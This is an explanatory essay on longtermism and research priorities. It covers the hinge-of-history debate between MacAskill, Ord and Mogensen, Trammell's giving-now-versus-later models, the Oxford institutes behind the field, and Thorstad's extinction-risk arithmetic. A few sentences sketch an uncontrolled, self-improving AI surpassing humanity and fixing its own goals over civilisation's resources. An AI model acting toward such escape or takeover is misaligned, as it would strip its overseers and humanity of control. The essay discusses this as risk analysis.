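# Research priorities under longtermism and transformative AI

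## Longtermism, transformative AI and the choice of what to study

A scholar has perhaps forty working years and a foundation has a fixed sum to give away, so each can pursue only a few of the questions that seem worth answering. They often choose by habit, following what supervisors work on or what journals accept. Since about 2000, a number of philosophers and economists, many of them at Oxford, have proposed choosing the questions whose answers would do most to improve the long-run future of humanity. They suspect that many of these questions concern advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because it may arrive within the lifetimes of people working today.

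The proposal already reaches people choosing their first research project. Effective Thesis' *Longtermism*, a guide for students of economics, philosophy and psychology, begins with the question of whether improving the far future is one of the key moral priorities of our time and, if so, how that should affect what we do. A doctoral student who answers yes might drop a thesis on school attendance for one on the economics of automated research. Whether she should switch depends on several ideas that need to be defined first.

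### The main terms

Longtermism is, roughly, the view that positively influencing the long-run future is a key moral priority. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), whose contributors include critics and supporters, uses the word in this sense, with "long-run" covering effects thousands or even millions of years away. Ordinary calls for long-term thinking concern the coming decades or perhaps the next century. When setting safety rules for virus laboratories, a health ministry that accepted longtermism would count the generations that a pandemic could prevent from existing as well as the patients in its hospitals today.

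Strong longtermism makes the long-run future the main priority. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) state it as the claim that what we do today often matters most for its effects on the distant future. They think this is true even if the long term begins as late as a hundred years from now. On the strong view, the ministry should put the laboratory rules ahead of the patients whenever the two compete for money and the rules have the greater expected long-run benefit. *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a 2019 working paper by Greaves and MacAskill, defended a claim about the value of actions, which Thornley's *Summary* of the paper calls axiological, and a claim about what people ought to do, which he calls deontic. The distinction matters because someone can agree that a gift to pandemic prevention would do the most good and still deny that anyone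 has a duty to make it.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. An example would be systems that could do nearly all office and laboratory work, cheaply enough that firms handed it over to them. The definition covers only effects, so a system could qualify without thinking like a human. An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. For example, a company's models might design a better model in a year, and that model might design its own successor in four months. Transformative AI could also arrive without an intelligence explosion, through the slow spread of ordinary systems, which would give institutions more time to adapt.

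An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The clearest example is an engineered virus that killed everyone, but the definition also covers disasters with survivors. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* lists unusually repressive and long-lived dictatorships, built with the help of AI, among the possible catastrophes. A trajectory change is a lasting change in how good the future is, other than by preventing extinction. Climate change could cause a harmful one, since, as Greaves and colleagues point out, a warmer climate might slow economic growth and leave civilisation worse off indefinitely. The two terms overlap, because preventing a permanent dictatorship both reduces an existential risk and changes a trajectory.

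Macrostrategy is the study of how present choices affect civilisation's long-run prospects. One macrostrategic question is how to divide the resources of space before anyone can reach them.

### From a vast future to a research priority

The reasoning that connects these ideas to a choice of research topic has five steps:

1. The future may be vast, and what happens in it matters as much as what happens now.
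2. This century may affect that future to an unusual degree.
3. Some of the decisions that will settle how it does so are still open.
4. Research could improve those decisions.
5. So that research deserves priority over other uses of the same time and money.

Each link can fail while the others hold.

Take the size of the future first. Greaves and colleagues offer a deliberately cautious sum. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, or ten million centuries. Suppose that ten billion people live in each century, and that humanity has only a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting to the end. The expected number of future people is then

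0.001 × 10⁷ × 10¹⁰ = 10¹⁴,

which is 100 trillion, or more than 10,000 times the number alive today. The sum leaves out any settlement beyond the Earth, which would raise it a great deal. It also comes entirely from one scenario, to which they assign one chance in a thousand. Anyone who thinks that small chances of enormous payoffs should not govern decisions has a reason to get off here.

The large number of future people matters only if people in the distant future count morally. *Introduction to longtermism* argues that they do with an example. If someone buries broken glass in a forest, it seems just as bad for a child to step on it in 500 years as in five. Economists who apply a positive rate of pure time preference disagree, since they give welfare less weight merely because it comes later. Even at a rate of 1 per cent a year, an injury in 500 years would have less than 1/140 of the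 weight of the same injury today. Greaves and colleagues reply that people sensibly prefer a pound now because they expect to be richer later, when a pound will matter less to them, but that this reason doesn't apply to pain.

The future may also contain more bad than good. If so, its size is not a reason to preserve it, though it could still be a reason to improve it.

The second step requires some way for present events to have lasting effects. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a putting green in a high wind, where the ball rolls about until it drops into a hole and stays there. They call conditions that last in this way persistent states. Extinction is one. A world in which AI systems make important decisions for governments and other institutions could be another, because people can copy the systems' code from machine to machine, so the systems and whatever values they have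 might last indefinitely.

Two of their calculations show how much can depend on such states. The first uses Jason Matheny's 2007 estimate that a $20 billion asteroid deflection system would halve this century's chance of an extinction-level impact, from one in a million to one in two million. Multiplied by 100 trillion people, that reduction saves 50 million lives in expectation, at $400 each. In the second, they suppose that £1 billion of grants could lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 per cent. A gift of £10,000 would then do as much good as saving 10,000 lives, compared with roughly four through the best short-term charities that help people. The asteroid estimate at least concerns a particular system, whereas the AI comparison depends on a supposed reduction in risk, which they regard as conservative.

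The asteroid case also shows that not every longtermist project needs the second step. Asteroids threaten one century about as much as another. But if people hand over important decisions to AI only once, the period beforehand is different, and questions about it cannot wait as questions about asteroids perhaps can. The second step fails if other centuries will offer as much influence as this one, or if the effects of present actions fade over time, which the Global Priorities Institute (2020) listed among its open research questions.

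Even in a decisive century, people might be unable to influence the outcome. If rivalry between companies and states set the pace of AI development regardless of what each of them preferred, studying the ideal pace would change nothing. Greaves and colleagues hold that humanity's fate is still undetermined. In 2021 they pointed to work at the AI company OpenAI and at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, as attempts to ensure that AI systems have the right values. The existence of these attempts is rather weak evidence that they can succeed.

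Research, the fourth step, helps only if somebody with power learns the result before deciding and decides differently because of it. Longtermists disagree here with most of the scholars they hope to recruit. According to *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2019), mainstream work in economics and policy treats the far future as too intractable to tackle directly, and favours economic growth or development as the best way to help it. The 2021 essay partly concedes this point, accepting that the long-run value of many actions is hard to predict but arguing that strong longtermism needs only some exceptions.

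The last step compares research with other uses of the money, and it does not follow from the other four alone. The money could instead pay for a biosecurity programme, or stay in a fund until a better opportunity comes along. Greaves and colleagues discuss both alternatives. They argue that even if nobody can yet show that any longtermist project beats the best short-term charity, more information might change that, so paying for it may be the best option available. Greaves and MacAskill had called this a "meta-option" in their 2019 paper. The argument seems right, but only where research can resolve the uncertainty at a reasonable price, since without that condition it would justify funding research for ever.

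The conclusion can also hold even if one step in the argument fails. For example, a person who cares only about people alive today can still want research on AI catastrophes, because such catastrophes might kill those people.

### The institutions and their agendas

Derek Parfit, a moral philosopher at Oxford, stated two of the underlying ideas early. Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the few thousand years of civilisation so far may be a tiny fraction of all civilised history. In *On What Matters* (2011), he wrote that we live during the hinge of history, a claim that philosophers still dispute.

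Nick Bostrom made existential risk a research subject. He published an analysis of human extinction scenarios in 2002 and, a year later, a paper on what humanity loses when it develops technology late. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which was initially set up for three years but lasted nineteen. During that time he also published *Existential risk prevention as global priority* (2013) and *Superintelligence* (2014). In a closing statement, the institute claimed a part in the origins of longtermism, AI alignment and AI governance, among other fields.

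The same statement gives the fullest account of how the institute closed. The Faculty of Philosophy, its home within the university, froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, which the statement attributes to "administrative headwinds". The faculty has not made its reasons public, as the philosophy news site Daily Nous noted in *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*.

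By then Oxford had a second centre, the Global Priorities Institute. It opened in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and a promise of £2 million more from two private donors, according to the entry *Global Priorities Institute* on the Effective Altruism Forum. The institute had close ties to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use their resources to do as much good as possible. Greaves and MacAskill (2017), in *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, gave it the mission of developing the movement's intellectual roots and gaining "widespread acceptance" of its core tenets throughout academia.

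That aim conflicts somewhat with open inquiry, but the agenda was fairly open. It started from the premise that nobody can solve every problem, so anyone who wants to do the most good has to rank them. "The long-termism paradigm" was the first of five topics under that heading, which also included animal welfare. Greaves and MacAskill defined long-termism as the view that the value of our actions depends primarily on their effect on the very long-term future, which is close to what writers now call strong longtermism. They asked whether unknown dangers justify discounting the future, whether the view holds outside total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by their total welfare, and whether making the future good might matter more than ensuring that there is one. They welcomed criticism of beliefs common in effective altruism as readily as defences of them.

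By February 2019 longtermism had become the main focus of the institute's own research, and animal welfare had moved to an appendix of topics for later. Greaves and colleagues now gave the paradigm two components: all consequences of an action matter, including the indirect ones, and a given harm or benefit matters equally wherever and whenever it occurs. They also amended the definition to say that long-run effects determine the *differences* in value between actions. This is an improvement, because someone choosing between actions needs to know only how they differ in value. The institute had also changed its mission to research on how to do good, and no longer mentioned winning acceptance for a movement's tenets.

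The October 2020 version widened the definition to include policies and set out more questions for economists. One question is how the value of reducing extinction risk depends on when the risk occurs. The Global Priorities Institute reasoned that reducing it now is especially valuable if the risk is high in the coming decades or centuries and very low afterwards, because those who survive the dangerous period can expect a long future. Its researchers left open whether the risk follows this pattern and whether economic growth would lower it by leading societies to spend more on safety.

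In November 2024 the Global Priorities Institute replaced its joint agenda with separate ones for philosophy, economics (including growth, inequality and AI) and psychology. One reader of the announcement objected to the psychology agenda. He argued that decisions about advanced technology happen inside institutions, so a programme to understand them should start with historians and political scientists as well as psychologists, and that neglecting such disciplines had probably made effective altruists late to AI governance. In the philosophy agenda, the Global Priorities Institute (2024) gave AI its own section because some people expect it to transform the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The philosophers dropped the heading "longtermism paradigm" because they found it somewhat confusing to name a whole research area after one view. They also stated that they did not collectively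 advocate any particular view. Their colleagues' work supports this to some extent. For example, David Thorstad published a challenge to the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value while he belonged to the institute.

The Global Priorities Institute closed eight months later, at the end of July 2025. The history on its website does not include a reason. Its agendas and papers remain online for others to use.

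Some of the work had already moved outside the university. In mid-2024, MacAskill, Max Dalton, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar started Forethought, a research group for AI macrostrategy modelled partly on the Future of Humanity Institute. At its public launch, Forethought said the most likely date for AI research to become mostly automated was two to eight years away. Its founders therefore chose questions that an intelligence explosion would make urgent, such as how to govern an automated military and what rights to give digital beings. They also chose to study what a really good future would look like. They expected to publish on their website and in online preprints, mainly for specialists in think tanks, companies and government. Two wealthy donors had given them enough money to run until about March 2026, and they were seeking another one to two million dollars.

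## What it means for this century to be unusually influential

The second step of the longtermist argument, that this century may have an unusually large effect on the future, is a cautious version of Parfit's claim that we live during the hinge of history. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, points out that Parfit only asserted this claim in passing in his books. MacAskill tried to make the claim precise enough to assess, and concluded that it is quite unlikely to be true.

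### Influence, danger and importance

"Important" can mean several things, so MacAskill more narrowly defines the influentialness of a time as how much expected good a unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly at that time. An earlier version of the argument, MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), describes a donor who can give extra resources to a longtermist in either of two periods, on condition that the recipient uses them for direct work and doesn't invest them. The more influential period is the one the donor should prefer. Money from 1600 is hard to compare with money today, so MacAskill suggests using one megajoule of usable energy as the unit, which might be grain in the past and oil now.

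How influential a century is depends on how much a person living then could change the long-term future, so even an uneventful century can be influential. More happened in the twentieth century than in the seventeenth, but a single person with long-term aims might have been able to change more in the seventeenth, because only about a fifth as many people were alive. A century can also be dangerous without being influential, as this one would be if extinction were likely and nobody could make it less likely.

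MacAskill distinguishes being influential from being pivotal. He imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have set the course of the whole human future but had no way of finding that out. The moment was pivotal, but the hunter-gatherer had little influence in MacAskill's sense. Influence depends on how much is at stake and on whether people understand it well enough to act, not on what they then do. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would become, and could have talked him out of politics, had great influence even if they never tried.

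Because the definition includes knowledge, it is useful for choosing research topics. Research could raise this century's influence if the century is pivotal but poorly understood, but better understanding won't help much if little is at stake.

### Saving, learning and acting now

MacAskill chose his definition to help decide whether altruists should give now or later. A fund that earns 5 per cent a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If its returns exceed world economic growth by one percentage point, it also becomes about seven times as large relative to the world economy. If civilisation might last a billion years, a delay of two centuries loses almost none of the future. The people who inherit the fund may also know more about how to use it. A longtermist therefore has a strong reason to save unless the present offers unusually good opportunities. MacAskill also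 counts time spent recruiting impartial altruists as a kind of saving.

Philip Trammell, an economist at the Global Priorities Institute, has modelled this choice. As MacAskill describes Trammell's basic model, the expected good that a philanthropist does at a given time depends on three factors: how much she spends, how quickly the returns to spending diminish, and a scale factor for the opportunities available at that time. This scale factor is influentialness. With the standard mathematical form for diminishing returns, the good done at time *t* is

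h(t) × x^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

where *x* is spending, h(t) is influentialness and γ, here between 0 and 1, sets how fast returns diminish. If γ is 0, money never loses its force, and the present must be 17,000 times as influential as the year 200 years from now to justify spending the whole fund today. If γ is 0.5, quadrupling the money only doubles the good. The larger fund then does about 130 times as much good, so the present need be only 130 times as influential.

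The model accounts for the yearly chance of extinction or lock-in separately, through the discount rate. That chance can matter more than any other factor. If returns don't diminish and each year brings a 1 per cent chance of an event that makes the fund useless, the expected gain from waiting 200 years falls from 17,000-fold to about 2,300-fold. At 5 per cent a year, the gain disappears and the donor does slightly better by spending at once. So a person who expects values to lock in within a few decades has little reason to set up a 200-year fund, however influential this century is compared with the rest of history.

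Trammell (2020) concluded in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* that, on standard assumptions, patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. His *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021) studied funders who support the same cause but differ in patience. In the simplest settings, the less patient funder pays for everything at first, while the patient one spends nothing until later. A law requiring charitable funds to pay out a minimum each year would cost a small, patient funder almost as much as confiscation. Two American senators proposed such a rule in 2021 for donor-advised funds, accounts in which donors set money aside for future gifts.

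In a 2020 talk, *Philanthropy timing and the hinge of history*, Trammell described the hinge as a time of high-impact opportunities that will soon vanish. The time limit matters because nobody has a reason to hurry to take an opportunity that will still exist in two centuries.

### The time of perils and value lock-in

MacAskill knows of two views on which the present would be special. One is that we live in a "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Nuclear weapons gave humanity the power to destroy itself, and we may soon be able to make pathogens that could kill everyone. On this view, the danger will pass within a few centuries because people will either become wise enough to control such technologies or spread to other planets.

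The view requires the risk to be unusual as well as high. If it will be higher still in 2300, people then may have more influence than we do. If it stays high forever, humanity probably has a short future, and protecting that future is worth less. Thorstad has worked this out formally. The view also requires people now to be unusually able to reduce the risk.

On the other view, a coming technology will let the people alive at the time keep their values in force indefinitely. MacAskill associates this view mainly with Bostrom and with Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk. They expect that an AI system able to improve its own intelligence could surpass all of humanity, perhaps within days or weeks. The preferences of the people who control the system, or the system's own goals if no one controls it, will then decide how civilisation uses the resources of the accessible universe.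 In his 2019 post, MacAskill adds a broader version, which he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, in which the decisive time is when people learn to engineer the motivations of the next generation, whether through AI, genetics or very effective brainwashing.

Unlike peril, lock-in could secure a good future as well as ruin one. The lock-in view also confines the decisive period to a few decades, so it is the bolder claim about timing.

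### One chance in a hundred million

MacAskill tests the claim that we are among the very most influential people ever, out of an astronomical number. He suggests reading "among the very most influential" as "among the top million". He then asks what the claim's prior probability is, meaning how probable it is before anyone looks at the particular evidence. To answer, he uses the Self-Sampling Assumption, which says that people should begin by treating themselves as randomly selected from everyone who ever lives. By that rule, a Scot should start with a probability of 100 in 5.4 million of being one of the 100 funniest people in Scotland.

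If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the prior for being in the top million is

10⁶ / 10¹⁴ = 10⁻⁸,

or 1 in 100 million. If humanity settles even 0.1 per cent of the stars in the galaxy, the number of people rises to about a trillion trillion and the prior falls to 1 in a million trillion. MacAskill compares that to dealing three royal flushes in a row.

Evidence can overcome a low prior, and the Bayes factor measures how much of it is necessary. It is a ratio of likelihoods: the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the new odds. Going from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 means going from odds of about 1 to 100 million to odds of 1 to 9, which takes a factor of about 11 million. MacAskill rounds this to 10 million. (A footnote in his chapter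 mistakenly defines the Bayes factor as the new odds themselves, but the calculation is right.)

For comparison, a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, and a factor of 100 conventionally counts as decisive. MacAskill saw only informal arguments for the time of perils and lock-in, supported by little data, few extrapolated trends and no well-understood mechanism. He could not see why they should count for much more than one good trial, let alone three million times as much.

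The 2019 post gives a more direct estimate of how often a century would seem like the hinge of history to people living in it, even if it were not. MacAskill suggests this has happened at least once in the past hundred centuries, which he thinks is conservative given the birth of Christianity, the Reformation, the Industrial Revolution and the world wars. If so, the appearance of living at the hinge has a Bayes factor of at most 100, which would raise the prior he was then using for a century from 1 in 100,000 to no more than 1 in 1,000.

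MacAskill also finds the hinge claim fishy, which he distinguishes from improbable. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet people rightly believe what they see when someone deals one. If the cards come out in perfect order by suit, though, they should suspect that nobody shuffled the pack, because that explanation is reasonably plausible and would make the order likely. Similarly, bad reasoning could easily convince people that they live at the hinge of history, so anyone who reaches that conclusion should suspect the reasoning.

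MacAskill names some likely sources of error in judging whether this century is unusually influential. Current events are vivid, and people who already want action on extinction risk have a motive to overstate that risk. Li Si, a minister of the Qin dynasty, urged his ruler to unify China because it was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Trains and bicycles have also caused needless alarm.

The argument from fishiness seems more robust than the arithmetic because it doesn't depend on how many people will ever live. But its strength depends on how badly people reason about such things, so a good forecasting record would weaken it.

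### Other priors and other versions of the claim

Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), replied in the comments on the 2019 post that its conclusion depends mostly on the uniform prior, which he thought was the wrong choice. He argued that early centuries should get more of the probability, because some decisive events, such as extinction or a permanent lock-in, prevent any later century from being decisive. Ord illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has failed to occur in *n* periods a chance of 1/(n + 2) of occurring in the next. With 2,000 centuries of *Homo sapiens* so far, that is 1 in 2,002. He preferred to count lives instead of years. Since about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, he got a prior of about 5 per cent for a decisive event in the next century, or 2.5 per cent on a variant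 of the rule.

MacAskill answered that, under the same rule, the first human being would have had a 50 per cent chance of being the strongest person ever, even if billions were sure to follow. The rule's probabilities also don't add up to one. In a population of exactly three, the chances of being the most influential person sum to three-quarters, although one of the three must be. Ord replied that he would not use the rule for strength, because an early record-holder doesn't prevent a stronger person from coming later. He also thought MacAskill's prior was too strong, because it gave almost no probability to extinction or permanent lock-in in the next century. Another reader observed that a uniform prior would have made it absurdly unlikely that people would reach the Moon within humanity's first million years. Someone else replied that priors like Ord's would have made it surprising that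 they took so long. Neither prior is clearly right, so the figure of 1 in 100 million looks much less secure than its precision suggests.

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022), a colleague of MacAskill's at the Global Priorities Institute, also objects to the version of the claim that MacAskill tested. Mogensen notes that Parfit thought humanity's survival was in doubt, whereas MacAskill's version includes a vast future population. If we knew this version was true, we would know that humanity was going to survive and could stop worrying about extinction.

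The obvious repair is to require only that the *expected* future population be vast, but Mogensen shows that this changes the prior. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the prior is E(1/*N*), the expected value of one divided by the population, where *N* is the number of people, in millions, among whom we might be the most influential. This can be far larger than 1/E(*N*), one divided by the expected population. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, E(1/*N*) is at least 0.1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, which is more than a trillion times the prior for a settled galaxy. Raising a prior of 1 in 77,000 to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 8,600, which is far less than 10 million but still requires a great deal of evidence.

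However, nearly all of the extra probability comes from futures in which nobody follows us, and nobody has shaped those futures for the better. MacAskill had also partly anticipated the objection. In a note added to the 2019 post in March 2020, he explained that he meant to assess the joint claim that we live in the most influential century *and* have an enormous future ahead. Those who believe in the time of perils or in lock-in, and who think we will probably survive if we act wisely, must give that joint claim a substantial probability. Mogensen is right that MacAskill's claim differs from Parfit's, but someone who accepts Parfit's and is fairly hopeful about survival cannot easily reject MacAskill's.

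Donors may not need to know whether we are among the most influential people of all time. They can't send money to the past, or reliably to a million years from now, so the useful comparison is with people who could actually receive it. MacAskill considers a narrower claim, that we are among the most influential people who will live in the next 1,000 years. If 100 billion people live in that period, the prior probability of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100,000, and raising it to 10% requires a Bayes factor of about 11,000. He accepts that this claim is much more plausible than the one about all time, but still doubts it because most reasons for thinking the present influential apply just as well to the next few centuries.

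### The growth of knowledge

MacAskill's second argument, which does not depend on priors, is that influence has risen over time, mainly because knowledge has grown, and knowledge should go on growing, so people after us should have more influence than we do. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that straw turned into mice. He would also have thought slavery natural and torture acceptable. We should prefer that he had passed his money on to us. The case is weaker for someone living in 1970, but scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and population ethics became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book. We still don't know how well civilisation could recover from a disaster or how to weigh tiny chances of enormous value.

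The argument for waiting assumes that later generations will have better values as well as more knowledge. MacAskill admits that someone who thinks values are just what each person happens to care about may not see the change in values as moral progress, and might prefer to act now rather than give money to people who care about other things. He also expects learning to slow eventually, at which point the losses from waiting would outweigh the gains.

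Mogensen finds the argument hard to interpret. MacAskill says that the probabilities in "expected good" are our own, yet he counts the ignorance of people in 1600 against them. To fix this, Mogensen suggests asking what they would have chosen by their own judgment if they had tried to do the most good, and then evaluating that choice by ours. He thinks the line between direct spending and investment is a deeper problem. Recruiting altruists counts as investment, but founding a religion that changes values for centuries seems to count as direct spending. If investment meant any spending for the sake of the distant future, everything longtermists do would be investment, and they would have no choice to make between the two. Research is also hard to classify, because scholars work today so that others can choose better later.

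His last objection bears most directly on the decision whether to spend or save. Suppose that at every date since 1600 a pound invested would have done as much expected good as a pound spent. Direct spending would have become more effective throughout, yet nobody would have had a reason to prefer saving. MacAskill traces the rise in what spending can achieve, but a donor needs to know how spending compares with saving at the same moment. This objection seems right, so the historical trend alone is not a reason to wait.

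The trend may still affect which research deserves priority. MacAskill suggested in 2019 that readers convinced by the argument from growing knowledge should view research more favourably, especially in social science and in moral and political philosophy. Research in these fields would have been a good investment in most centuries. Someone who expects lock-in soon would instead favour questions whose answers are useful only within the next thirty years.

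### From an unusual era to an unusual century

MacAskill argues against the hinge claim but thinks several features of our time should shift opinion considerably towards it. If humanity has a long future, we live very early in it. We also live on a single planet, so one disaster could reach everyone. Any one person's resources are a relatively large share of the total, and people can communicate with almost anyone almost instantly, which will be impossible between stars. But he adds that humanity may stay mostly on Earth for tens of thousands of years, and that other planets would offer little protection from a hostile superintelligence, which accounts for almost two-thirds of the existential risk Ord estimates for this century.

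He regards fast growth as the strongest consideration. The world economy grows by about 3.5 per cent a year. Even 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy, so the present pace must be temporary. If the future depends on how people handle a few inventions, those inventions are more likely to come while invention is fast. But rapid change also makes long-term plans harder to carry out, which reduces what longtermists can achieve.

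Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy and of the charity evaluator GiveWell, takes these considerations further in his 2021 *The "most important century" blog post series*, which argues that every reasonable view of humanity's future is "wild". Even if people start settling the galaxy only 100,000 years from now, we would still live in the tiny fraction of its history when the galaxy goes from nearly lifeless to largely populated, and we would be among the first of an enormous number of people. Our place in history could be ordinary only if humanity has no great future.

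This argument is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the hinge claim because it sounds extraordinary. But it only supports the claim that our era is unusual, and that era might include a thousand centuries. Karnofsky uses AI to argue that this century in particular is unusual. For most of history, more resources led to more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources. This loop broke when greater wealth stopped leading to more children. He thinks AI systems that automated science could restore it, and he judged them more likely than not to arrive this century, though he noted that there was no real field of AI forecasting to check his estimate.

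A concession by MacAskill makes this last move easier than his figure of 10 million suggests. He reasons that anyone who sees a 10 per cent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should see at least a 10 per cent chance that it falls in our own 10,000 years. Spread evenly over 100 centuries, that gives this century 0.1 per cent. MacAskill's own credence in 2019 was 0.1 to 1 per cent, a range he called "very made-up and very unstable". Raising 0.1 per cent to 10 per cent takes a Bayes factor of about 110. That is strong evidence by ordinary standards, but specific findings about when AI will arrive and what it will do could conceivably supply it.

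Karnofsky also comes close to MacAskill's distinction between pivotal and influential. By "most important century" he means that people alive now have a chance to affect huge numbers of later people, *if* they can understand the situation well enough to find helpful actions. He isn't sure that they can, since many actions might make things worse. In his "Call to Vigilance", he therefore asks convinced readers to do whatever is robustly good and otherwise to put themselves in a better position to act later. In practice this is close to MacAskill's advice, although Karnofsky expects the moment to act to come much sooner.

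### MacAskill's change of focus

Although MacAskill doubted the hinge claim in 2019, he found it plausible that longtermists should put significant resources into whatever would be best if it were true, whether their credence in it was 30 per cent or just 0.1 per cent. A very large future makes the prior probability of the claim small, but it also makes the stakes very large. This argument relies on letting small chances of enormous payoffs govern decisions, and MacAskill himself lists how to evaluate such chances among the unsolved problems of ethics. He expected credence in the claim to matter more for how longtermists divide their money between reducing near-term risks and saving.

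By 2025 his priorities had changed. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers, he said he was working to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as humans. He took seriously the possibility that it would arrive within three to five years. The interviewer asked what he now thought of his scepticism about the hinge.

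MacAskill replied that he had been informally comparing two ways of forecasting. Taking the "outside view" means assuming that long-run trends will continue and that the present is not special, while taking the "inside view" means reasoning from how a particular process works. He thought that inside-view reasoners around him had consistently made better forecasts about the spread of COVID-19, the date of a vaccine, solar power and progress in AI. He also thought the evidence about AI had greatly improved. Models were doing fairly well on tests of machine-learning research, and researchers had documented fast growth in computing power and in the efficiency of algorithms. Investment in AI was also rising from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once, so he expected unusually fast progress in the next five to ten years.

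The forecasting record is evidence that these people reason better than the charge of fishiness implies, but the evidence is limited. MacAskill said he wished he had run the test more formally, and people tend to remember the forecasts that came true. Predicting an epidemic's course some months ahead is also rather different from judging whether a donor can do more good now than in 2200.

The evidence about AI supports the claim more strongly than the general facts about growth and a single planet. In 2020 MacAskill complained that the case for this century being unusually influential lacked both data and trend extrapolations, and by 2025 it had some of both. The point about investment also separates the coming decade from later ones, which the general facts could not do. If human-level AI may be a few years away and could fix values permanently, the yearly risk in Trammell's model becomes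 high enough to undermine the case for a 200-year fund. The argument for waiting until we know more also fails in practice, since the better-informed people of the future may never get to decide.

This shows that the present may be pivotal, but MacAskill's definition of influence also requires understanding, and he acknowledged that we have little. When asked to picture a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings, he said he had "no clue" what it would look like. He chose the new work partly because early research on AI misalignment turned out to be enormously influential, though he had thought it fanciful when he attended seminars on it in 2012 and 2013.

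MacAskill's change of view addresses part of the earlier argument. He no longer trusts the outside view and has better evidence for a short timetable, but his reply did not return to the prior or say how large a Bayes factor the new evidence deserves. Given what he had written in 2019 about 0.1 per cent, he also did not need a high credence in the hinge to justify the change. He volunteered that superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, do not share many of his current views. For anyone who agrees with them about AI, the case for saving and Mogensen's objections to it are about as strong as they were in 2020.

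## Reducing extinction risk or improving the future that follows

If this century is pivotal, people who want to influence it well still have to decide whether to make humanity more likely to survive or to make the future better if it does. A virologist who develops tests for engineered pathogens is working on survival. A lawyer who works out which rights digital beings should have is mostly trying to improve the future, because a bad answer could make it worse without causing human extinction.

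Researchers who prioritize survival will study pandemics, nuclear war and the control of AI systems, and will want good estimates of how large each danger is. Population ethics, constitutional design and the ownership of space matter much less if the only aim is to avoid disaster, but researchers will turn to them if their priority is the quality of the future.

Longtermists have mostly put survival first. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that they overrate the value of survival unless the danger of extinction will soon pass. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, accepts that survival matters enormously but thinks there is even more to gain from improving the future that follows.

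### The value of survival at a constant risk

Thorstad begins with a simple model, which Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, credits to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century that humanity survives is worth *v*. Every century also carries the same risk *r* of extinction, after which nothing has any value. The chance of getting through the first *i* centuries is (1−r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

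v(1−r) + v(1−r)² + v(1−r)³ + … = v(1−r)/r.

If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent in every century, the expected value of the whole future is only four times the value of a single century, compared with 999 times if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from r to (1−f)r, and leaves later risks as they were. Humanity's chance of getting through the century rises by fr. Getting through is worth *v* for this century plus v(1−r)/r for all the later ones, which comes to v/r. The gain is therefore

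fr × v/r = fv.

Cutting this century's extinction risk by a given fraction is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. When the risk is high there is more of it to remove, but humanity will probably not last long afterwards, and the two effects balance exactly. Halving the risk is worth half a century's value (0.5v), whether from 20 to 10 per cent or from 2 to 1. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century. If the same effort instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing one point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20 per cent and 0.5v when it is 2 per cent.

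A century of human life is still worth a great deal, but the result changes the comparison with ordinary charity. In the AI example from Greaves and colleagues, a gift of £10,000 did as much good as saving 10,000 lives. With ten billion people in each century and a constant risk of 20 per cent, the same gift saves about five lives, while the best short-term charities would save roughly four. Nearly all of the original advantage came from assuming that humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting ten million centuries. If the risk were constant, it would have to be about one in 1.4 million per century to give humanity that chance. According to a summary of his *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad thinks that such calculations go wrong by assuming a reduction in the total risk over a very long future instead of the risk in a single century.

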